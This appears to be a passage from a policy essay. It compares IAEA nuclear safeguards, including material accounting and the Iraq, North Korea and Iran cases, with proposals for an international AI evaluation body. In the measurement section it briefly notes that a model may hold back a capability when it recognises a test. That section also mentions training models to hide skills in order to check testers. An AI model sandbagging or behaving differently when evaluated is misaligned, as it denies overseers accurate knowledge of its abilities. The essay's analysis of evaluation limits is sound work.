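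Between visits, the inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A seal doesn't stop anyone from opening a container, but it shows if someone has. If the seals are intact and the cameras have recorded without a gap, the inspectors can trust their last measurement instead of repeating it. They call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If the record is broken, they have to measure the material again, which is possible only if they can find it.

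Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths. A laboratory can pick out single particles from the dust and measure how enriched their uranium is. A plant that has declared only reactor-grade uranium, usually enriched to below 5%, should not have particles at 60%. Particles lodge in cracks and ventilation ducts, so an operator hiding past work has trouble removing them all. Suspicious particles may also have arrived on second-hand equipment, and inspectors have to rule that out before they accuse anyone.

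At the end of each year, the agency draws a conclusion about each country. If a country has only a comprehensive agreement, the agency normally concludes that the country's declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. If an Additional Protocol is also in force and inspectors have found nothing suspicious, it can conclude that all the country's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. Outsiders most want this second conclusion, but many countries have never received it.

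### The arithmetic of missing plutonium

Accountants at a nuclear plant calculate the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

$$\text{MUF}=\text{opening stock}+\text{receipts}-\text{shipments}-\text{closing stock}$$

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 290 kg and ends with 124 kg. It should have 130 kg, so its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 6 kg. The gap could arise without theft, because every scale and radiation detector is slightly wrong, some powder sticks to the inside of pipes, and the errors add up. If their combined effect follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 3 kg, the MUF of a plant with no theft will usually fall within 3 kg of zero but will occasionally be much larger.

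The inspectors must choose an alarm level. If they accept false alarms at 5% of honest plants, the level is 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or about 4.9 kg. The 6 kg in the example would set off the alarm, although an honest plant would show a figure that high about once in 44 years.

To be 95% sure of catching a real loss, the loss has to be large enough that measurement error hides it only 5% of the time. It must therefore lie another 1.645 standard deviations above the alarm level:

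$$L=(1.645+1.645)\times 3\ \text{kg}\approx 9.9\ \text{kg}$$

The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make a first bomb. At this plant the inspectors would catch an 8 kg loss about 85% of the time. They could lower the alarm level, but then they would falsely accuse honest operators more often. Better measurement would help more. If the standard deviation fell to 2.4 kg, the smallest loss they could reliably detect would be about 8 kg.

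Losses are much harder to detect at large plants. A reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, might handle 8 tonnes of plutonium in a year. If the measurement error is 1% of that, the standard deviation is 80 kg and the smallest reliably detectable loss is about 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs. Inspectors at such plants therefore take stock more often, build instruments into the pipework and rely heavily on cameras and seals. These calculations apply only to plants that the inspectors know about.

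### From the inspector to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the country to correct it and reports it to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

The Board can spread these steps over a long period. It found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, but reporting the breach required another resolution, which the Board did not pass until 9 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. A resolution adopted in June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), had left the timing and content of the report for later. A delay can give a country time to cooperate or give diplomats time to avoid a fight, and outsiders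 may find it hard to tell which.

If the country does not correct the breach, the Board can cut off assistance from the agency and its members, and ask for the return of equipment and material they supplied. The General Conference can suspend the country's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. These measures hurt only a country that values the agency's help. The Security Council can go much further by imposing binding sanctions or authorising force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either. Those members are the five countries that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons.

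### Iraq: inspectors missed one programme, then cleared another

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. By the 1980s inspectors were visiting its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year, and they found the declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq had thousands of people working on enriching uranium for a bomb, some of them at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq had revived an old American method that separates uranium with large magnets, and Western intelligence agencies largely missed it too.

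Iraq's accounts of its declared fuel were accurate, but outsiders drew the wrong conclusion from them. Much of the fault for this failure of detection lay in a system that had taught inspectors to check declarations rather than look for what was missing from them. Safeguards on the declared fuel still had some value. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq started a crash plan to extract highly enriched uranium from that fuel for a single weapon, and it had to work around the inspection schedule. The Gulf War ended the attempt.

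After the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes and let inspectors go anywhere. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment magnets. That September Iraq held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to hand back documents about the bomb programme. By 1998 inspectors had dismantled the programme and found no sign that Iraq could still make weapons material. They were working in a defeated country under severe sanctions and the threat of more bombing, advantages that an ordinary safeguards agreement does not provide.

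IAEA inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, told the Security Council that three months of intrusive inspections had found no evidence or plausible sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators concluded in 2004 that the programme had ended in 1991, confirming the agency's finding.

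In this case, the two governments had decided to trust their own judgement over a clean report. The agency had not missed a weapon, and no breach had gone unpunished. It had earned its technical reputation since 1991, but many officials in Washington remembered how much it had missed before then, and some wanted the war for other reasons. A good inspection record makes a clean report more believable only to people who are willing to believe it.

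### North Korea: caught early, armed anyway

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium once, from damaged fuel rods, and had obtained less than 100 grams. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so they could estimate when the plutonium had been separated by measuring the americium. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over several years. The plutonium it handed over also did not match the waste it was supposed to have come from.

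American satellite photographs showed two sites where North Korea seemed to have hidden more waste. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

The inspectors had done their job within a year of arriving, with help from satellites that the agency did not own. The Council replied in May with a resolution that asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. China abstained. North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of past plutonium production. The Board then suspended all but medical assistance, one of the few penalties it controls. North Korea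 responded by leaving the agency, though it remained a party to the NPT.

Later that year, North Korea agreed in a deal with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants, which the referral had not achieved. In exchange it got fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The inspectors in the country were there to monitor the frozen plants, so they were poorly placed to find an enrichment programme somewhere else. The deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT.

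North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, more than 13 years after the agency's referral, and tightened them repeatedly. Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

The agency now monitors North Korea mainly by satellite. An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani* reports that Grossi told the Board on 18 November 2026 that North Korea was expanding its enrichment plant at Yongbyon and had finished the extension's exterior by late October. He called the continuing programme a clear breach of Security Council resolutions. Satellites can show construction, but nobody outside North Korea can measure the plant's output.

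### Iran from 2002 to the strikes of 2025

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The agency had inspected Iran since the 1970s and hadn't found either. This was partly because Iran was still under the old version of Code 3.1 and could argue that it did not yet have to declare Natanz. But Iran had also carried out undeclared nuclear work since the mid-1980s, which no version of the rules allowed.

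Inspectors did better once they knew where to look. Iran had tested centrifuges at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. It delayed sampling there for months and refurbished the rooms, but the inspectors' cloths still picked up particles of enriched uranium. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it provisionally, without ratifying it.

The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, after more than two years of European diplomacy. Iran stopped applying the protocol that month. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and cooperate with the agency, then passed a series of sanctions when Iran did not comply. Iran kept enriching uranium. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that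 it was building another enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. The information had again come from intelligence agencies rather than ordinary inspections.

Sanctions probably helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal, although a new Iranian president and secret talks with Washington mattered too. The deal capped enrichment at 3.67% and gave inspectors much closer access than a safeguards agreement alone. In return, the Security Council suspended its earlier sanctions. In 2018 the United States left the deal even though the agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits. Iran began to exceed them the next year. In February 2021 it stopped applying both the Additional Protocol and the modified design rule, and inspectors lost access to the workshops where it made centrifuges.

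By June 2025 the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer. Its inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that. The agency counts 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, as a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. About 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains that much, so the stock was enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

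The inspectors were therefore excellent at detecting Iran's declared stock, but less sure about what Iran had never declared. They had spent years asking about uranium traces at several undeclared locations without getting satisfactory answers. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over those locations was non-compliance, though it did not find that Iran was building a bomb.

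### Iran since the strikes

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and on 22 June the United States attacked three of them. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that no country can suspend a safeguards agreement, whatever the circumstances.

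The IAEA and Iran tried to restore inspectors' access in stages. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting every declared plant, including the bombed ones. On 19 November the IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors were back in Iran and had visited many of the plants that the June attacks had not hit. The following day the Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's stockpile, and Iran declared that the Cairo agreement was no longer in force.

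Early in 2026 the agency had to rely on commercial satellite images. It saw regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency asked for access, and Iran answered that the site had come under illegal attack. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped a second time.

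Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant from 1 to 3 June. The agency had no access to Iran's other declared plants in the period covered by Grossi's June report, and Iran gave it no information about them. He reported that the agency could not determine the size, composition or location of the enriched uranium stockpile. It also could not count Iran's centrifuges or confirm that Iran had stopped enriching uranium. It did not know the exact location of a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors had been due to visit in June 2025.

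Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* describes a further report, from 13 November, with much the same result. Inspectors had returned to Bushehr in September but seen nothing else, and the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. The Iranian outlet Tabnak's account of the same report, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), stresses that this does not prove that Iran has diverted anything. That is correct, but the finding is still adverse because the agency cannot confirm that Iran has complied.

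The agency knew the size of Iran's declared uranium stockpile to within a few kilograms, and lost track of it after two of the agency's own member states bombed the sites and Iran then kept the inspectors out. That makes it hard to call this a failure of detection in the same sense as Iraq before 1991. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants, so it may well have delayed a weapon, but it also ended the agency's continuous tracking of the material most useful for making one. According to The Straits Times, the agency believes that more than 200 kg of the 60% enriched uranium remains at one site, but it cannot check.

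Iran argues that inspecting bombed sites is unsafe and that nobody can expect normal safeguards from a country under attack. The agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. Iran's argument is more convincing for a collapsed tunnel than for the declared plants that the June 2025 attacks did not affect, many of which inspectors visited that autumn. Iran also seems to want to use access as a bargaining tool. The Arms Control Association reports that President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

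The Board finally reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed the resolution, and the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) lists another 13 countries as cosponsors, including Argentina and Japan. Russia, China and Niger voted against it. Russia and China had joined Iran in a statement that the decision had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. The charge of politicisation is easiest to make against the sponsor that had bombed the plants in question. But Iran's failure to explain the uranium traces dates from long before the bombing, and the agency's own staff had documented it.

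Few observers expected the referral to achieve much. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, who called it "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would probably block any action. The UN's earlier sanctions had already returned in 2025, after talks on restoring the nuclear deal failed, so the Council had used much of its leverage short of force.

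In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Grossi suggested "incremental steps" towards a return of inspectors. At the Board meeting on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). By then inspectors had not seen the bombed plants for 17 months. The agency normally checks uranium enriched to 60% about once a month.

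## Whether the IAEA comparison fits an AI evaluation body

The proposal for an intergovernmental AI agency modelled on the IAEA has serious defenders, but their best arguments are more about computer chips than about testing models. The evidence so far gives only weak support to the idea that a company-funded body could earn the kind of trust nuclear inspectors have, and being paid by the companies it inspects is only part of the reason.

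### Counting chips instead of uranium

Inspectors need something they can count, and Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggests computing power, or "compute". In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), he notes that developers train frontier models on huge numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that are expensive and hard to hide. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2. Belfield thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030. A training run of that size would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, comparable to the output of the largest nuclear power plants.

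Few companies can make AI chips, and many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, controls goods that have both civilian and military uses, and Belfield counts more manufacturers for each of these, between 6 and 59.

His International AI Agency would set safety standards, check that countries and companies follow them, and help poorer countries benefit from AI. At first it might monitor data centres remotely, for example by sending a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but nothing about the computation. Later, inspectors might visit data centres to run tests and look for tampering.

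A companion treaty, Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, would supply the penalty by allowing only countries that met the agency's standards to import the most advanced chips. This resembles the bargain in the NPT. It could also work faster than the Security Council, because exporters could stop shipping. But a country would keep the chips it already had, and the threat would have little effect on a country that makes its own chips or controls their export.

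Belfield openly assumes that progress will keep depending on more compute. If developers learn to do more with fewer chips, counting chips becomes less useful. Suppose that training a model able to help design a biological weapon takes 10²⁶ operations today, and that better methods halve the requirement every year (an invented rate). After five years it would take about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the agency would have to lower its threshold by a factor of 32 and inspect many more data centres. Nuclear inspectors have faced nothing like this, and their figure of 8 kg of plutonium has stood for decades.

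### The critics and the replies

Critics have said since 2023 that governments do not agree about the dangers of AI the way they agreed about the dangers of nuclear weapons when they founded the IAEA. Belfield replied that the leading governments already accepted that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that evaluations would show how serious the threat was. He was partly right, in that tests and security incidents in 2026 produced a good deal of evidence that many governments took seriously, but they still disagree about who should be in charge. More evidence may not change that, because a government can believe that AI is dangerous and still not want foreign inspectors in its data centres.

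A second criticism is that AI is software and inspectors cannot weigh it. Belfield accepts this for a finished model but not for training, which needs buildings, chips and electricity. His reply holds for the months of training, but afterwards someone can carry the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, out of the building on a drive. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy raises a similar objection in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), calling an IAEA for AI unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control. Belfield wants developers to guard their weights better, but he reported in 2024 that none of them met the third of RAND's five security levels, so they were unlikely to stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee.

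Some critics add that the IAEA failed. Belfield answers that, according to most assessments, it has been remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and watching for violations. He wrote this before the agency lost track of Iran's uranium, though its inspection methods did not cause that.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. The worry about distraction is reasonable, because AI that reads medical scans and AI that guides a weapon need different rules, and an agency that counts chips would be little use for either. Belfield's plan leaves room for those rules, since it covers only the largest training runs and perhaps five to ten companies. But governments have a limited number of officials who understand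 AI, and those negotiating a treaty would have less time to write rules for hospitals.

Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, makes a related complaint in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He said that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He would rather enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Enforcement could start sooner and would reach American companies that sell in Europe, but it would not reach a government laboratory in a country that ignores European law. An international agreement would still be useful in that case.

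Other writers prefer a comparison with aviation. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* observes that governments tightly restricted nuclear technology from the start, whereas AI is already part of daily life, much as flying is. Belfield describes a proposal for an International AI Organisation that would certify countries' own systems of regulation, roughly as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. Belfield's own proposed agency would check individual companies and data centres. Governments would probably find the aviation model easier to accept. It suits accidents, which everyone wants to prevent, but offers less protection against a government that is hiding something.

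### What the strikes on Iran did to the argument

The war in Iran has made the charge of inflated expectations harder to answer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who now campaigns for outside audits, addressed the charge during the bombing in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*. He says he is a fan of the idea, and thinks such an agency would need access to data centres and chip supply chains, and a reputation for caring only about the facts. The IAEA arguably had comparable access and that reputation in Iran, and hardly anyone doubted its main findings, but they did not prevent the war. Brundage concludes that an IAEA for AI may prove necessary for some purposes but would not be sufficient.

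Like Belfield, Brundage expects chips to be easier to monitor than nuclear material. He notes that there is only one TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, and only one ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing them, while nine countries have nuclear weapons. This comparison is loose because it is between suppliers and nuclear-armed states. Belfield's count of manufacturers is a like-for-like comparison, and it supports the same conclusion.

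Brundage's most useful idea is the "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium, but they could not see whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether they had. An AI agency might likewise track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but find it much harder to track the top hundred. It might also fail to notice that a company had switched off a safety feature because the feature was slowing automated research.

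An AI evaluation body may also have less time to respond than the IAEA does. Diplomats designed the 2015 nuclear deal to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that they could respond if it broke the limits. Brundage thinks the equivalent period for AI could be hours or even seconds, though he says the most dangerous activities may take months and nobody knows yet. If the period is only hours, an agency that reports to a board of governments will be too slow, however accurate it is. He hopes AI systems could do some of the auditing. But outsiders would then need a reason to trust the auditing system, and that is hard to provide when they cannot yet verify the systems it would audit.

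A close copy of the nuclear system would also send inspectors to countries that have no frontier models. The NPT does not require its five nuclear-armed members to accept inspections, and most frontier developers are in two of them, the United States and China. Belfield's agency could work only if those two countries opened their data centres to inspectors. This is conceivable, since American and Soviet officers began inspecting each other's missile sites in 1988. But they did so under a deal between two rivals that each wanted to see what the other had, and the IAEA was not involved.

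### Why a model is harder to measure than plutonium

Nuclear accounting works because nuclear material cannot be copied. If someone takes 8 kg of plutonium from a plant, the plant has 8 kg less, and inspectors have some chance of noticing. Someone who steals an AI model takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. Computer logs might show that someone had copied the file, but the developer keeps the logs, and a skilled thief might alter them.

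Inspectors could account for chips as they do for plutonium, and chips are easier to count. An inspector who finds 99,990 of 100,000 declared chips knows that ten are missing, whereas weighing plutonium powder involves measurement error. But the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model, and a count doesn't show which. Accounting for chips, the object Belfield identifies, also would not tell inspectors what a model can do.

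For that they need capability tests, which show only the minimum a model can do. Breaking into a practice network shows that a model can do so, but a model that doesn't break in may have had poor tools or too few attempts, or may have held back because it recognised the test.

A simple calculation shows how much the number of attempts matters. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a certain network each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that a tester sees no success in 100 attempts is

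$$(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 0.37$$

If a model breaks in on 1% of its attempts, a tester who runs 100 attempts will see no successes more than a third of the time. A criminal who let the model try 1,000 times would almost certainly succeed. After 100 failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 3%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 failures in a row.

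Even then, the limit applies only to the conditions of the test. Someone who gives the model better tools may raise its success rate to 20%, which more attempts with the old tools would not have predicted. Nuclear inspectors can measure a radiation detector's error by testing it on samples whose contents they know. AI researchers can do something similar by training a model to hide a particular skill and seeing whether testers find it. This gives some evidence of how good the testers are, but when they test an ordinary new model, they have no known answer to check their results against.

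A capability test is therefore more like the cotton cloths that inspectors wipe over surfaces than like the scales. A particle of highly enriched uranium on a cloth is strong evidence that somebody enriched uranium, but a clean cloth proves little by itself. The IAEA therefore combines the cloths with other evidence and limits what it concludes. An AI evaluator could likewise report that it found no dangerous ability under stated conditions, without calling the model safe.

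### A company-funded body beside the IAEA

These measurement problems would affect any evaluator, public or private. A company-funded body such as SAFA would have other problems, which are easiest to see by comparing its reported design with the IAEA's.

| Feature | IAEA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Treaties that bind the inspected country | An agreement among companies |
| Subjects | States, which answer for the companies on their territory | Companies that choose to join |
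| Access | A legal right to inspect, wider under an Additional Protocol | Undecided, but dependent on the developers' consent |
| Funding | Assessed contributions from about 180 members | Unknown, though Hassabis expected mostly industry money |
| Escalation | The Board, then the Security Council | None reported |

The difference in the second row matters for enforcement. When a private company that runs a nuclear plant refuses to admit an inspector, its government has broken an agreement and can send the police to open the door. SAFA would have no government answerable for the company in this way, so if a developer refused to hand over a model, SAFA could complain only to the developer.

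A willing company might nevertheless show evaluators more than a state shows the IAEA. Countries let inspectors into sensitive plants under tight restrictions, whereas Regroup Playbook reports that some AI developers have begun giving outside evaluators the same level of access as staff. Where developers really grant it, such access could reveal a good deal, but evaluators have no right to keep it after they report something the company dislikes.

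An obvious objection to SAFA is that the companies it inspects would pay for it. The same objection applies to the IAEA, whose members pay for their inspector and sit on the board that governs it. But an IAEA member that withholds its contribution still owes the money, while SAFA's founders might owe nothing if they stopped paying.

Having few payers also makes a budget fragile. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paid equal shares, one departure would remove a third of the money. The IAEA faces similar pressure, because the United States' share of its regular budget is about a quarter. But the countries that inspectors worry about usually pay little. Iran's share, for example, is well under 1%, and most of the IAEA's safeguards money comes from governments that want to know what Iran is doing. SAFA would get most of its money from its three founders, which would also be the main companies it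 evaluates.

Competition might help a little. Google has some interest in a strict test of OpenAI's models, and Amazon's researchers reported the weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5. But all three companies would benefit from a cheap process that reassured customers and lawmakers. They would also be hurt by findings that made frontier models in general look unsafe, which an honest body would sometimes have to publish.

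A company can also leave more easily than a country. A country that leaves the NPT alarms its neighbours and may face sanctions, though sanctions on North Korea took years to arrive. A company could leave SAFA and say the process had become too slow. Leaving would be harder if large customers, insurers or the law required membership.

Public money doesn't guarantee independence either. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI whose named funders are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticize the panel for not disclosing the amounts or conditions of this funding, or its members' individual interests. They say this is not evidence of capture. They recommend pooling the contributions, so that nobody can connect a particular government's money to a particular result,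 and separating the scientific work from the UN office that hosts the secretariat. They also point out that the panel warns against relying on developers' tests of their own systems but bases many of its claims about AI's abilities on evidence from developers. A body that cannot run its own tests will have to rely on such evidence, whoever funds it.

People can also make the opposite mistake of expecting too much of the IAEA, which has no general power to stop a country from switching on a reactor. In its 2023 text, OpenAI called for an authority that could restrict how companies deploy their models, which would require more power than the IAEA has. An AI body modeled closely on the IAEA would examine the models and send governments an accurate report, which they might debate for a year.

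A government with authority over a company can act much faster. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the US order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had to switch both models off for everybody because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Tucker and colleagues rightly object that the order rested on officials' discretion, with no statutory process. But the episode suggests that an AI evaluator's findings would have the most effect if it reported to the government of the developer's home country, provided that the law specified what should happen next.

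### Nuclear methods that need no treaty

An AI evaluator could use some of the IAEA's methods now, without waiting for governments to negotiate. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools and assesses how technically difficult an AI version of each would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could start. She takes no position on whether to create an IAEA for AI.

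The IAEA uses these tools in "state evaluation", its roughly annual judgement of a country's whole nuclear programme. Analysts compare the country's declarations with what inspectors collected and with outside information, such as news reports and tips from other governments. A government that lies in its declaration therefore has to make the lie fit evidence it doesn't control. Krawec recommends the same overlap of evidence for AI, drawn from public sources, voluntary disclosures and third-party checks.

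She rates a public database as the easiest tool to copy. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts on nuclear subjects twice a day. Software labels each item by country, facility and likely relevance. Analysts, each responsible for certain countries, then remove the mistakes, which takes them five minutes to an hour a day. An AI version could collect model releases, patent filings and chip shipments. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any developer or government. It might reveal that a company was building a much larger data centre than it had announced, but not how well the company's next model could hack.

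Voluntary reporting comes next in Krawec's ranking. Developers already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks. She would like them to add incidents, known misuse, participation in outside audits and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. She thinks the threat of legislation might persuade companies to agree. In the nuclear system, countries report voluntarily on top of what they must report, so inspectors can check one set of figures against another. The AI version would lack this check, and a company that reports no incidents may have had none or may have decided not to mention them.

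Krawec gives a low rating to a full inventory of the hardware in each data centre, because an authority would need the power to demand it. Even without a treaty, a national government could require inventories from data centres on its own territory and keep them confidential, as the IAEA does with countries' declarations.

Evaluators could also borrow the idea of a seal. A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one weight in a model would almost certainly change the code. An evaluator could record the hash of the model it tested and later compare it with the hash of the model on the company's servers, if the company allowed it. This would show whether the developer had changed the weights after the test, but not whether it had changed the safeguards or tools around the model, which can matter just as much.

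The agency has also depended on people outside it, such as the opposition group that exposed Natanz. At AI companies, employees are the people most likely to know about a hidden problem. An evaluator wouldn't need a treaty to give them a confidential way to report it, but protecting them from dismissal or prosecution falls to national law.

### What governments have asked for, and what they have signed

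On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal, backed by other governments, for an international body to oversee AI development. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed body to the IAEA. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission a day later, and Regroup Playbook has since put the number above 30.

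They wanted companies to test models before release and give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models crossed certain capability thresholds. Agreeing to "explore" an institution would commit members to little. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds.

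The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the original list, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Two days before the appeal, Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. American and Chinese officials were discussing a channel for concerns about AI, which could help in an emergency but would not give either country the right to inspect anything.

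In his address to the Security Council on 23 September, Altman asked for common standards so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also said companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. Government leaders at the UN that month suggested many different instruments. Regroup Playbook lists global principles from Britain, a UN convention from Türkiye and a framework convention from Singapore, among others.

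On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body with a narrower task. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), it would set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of serious security incidents, which the scientists want made public eventually. They also want developers to keep such models "air-gapped" (disconnected from outside networks) at first. Air-gapping would avoid part of the measurement problem, since an inspector can check cables and network equipment without knowing the limits of what a model can do, but it would cover only the period before release. A few days before the letter, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the existing AI Act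 was enough to deal with the risk of rogue systems.

The Paris call of 9 November brought in some of the countries that had stayed out in September. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and said the list was still open. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine companies and nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan. It adds "verification" to the areas in which the signatories want immediate results. The United States and China are on neither list.

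The declaration creates no international body. Its signatories agree to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for sharing information about incidents would help. They also promise to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would help outsiders compare models. Developers commit to having ways to shut their models down, even during training and internal use. They make a looser promise on outside testing, agreeing to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators where appropriate and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could reasonably read that as permission to keep its current testing arrangements.

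Austria has proposed basing a UN body that would draft AI rules in Vienna, where the IAEA has its headquarters, according to Life.ru's *Канцлер Австрии призвал установить международный контроль над ИИ*. At a summit in Barbados, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged governments to agree by next year on a framework with independent oversight (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December to build support for a larger UN dialogue in May 2027. Neither meeting can give inspectors access to an American or Chinese data centre unless that country's government agrees.

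## Industry inspection in nuclear power and chemicals

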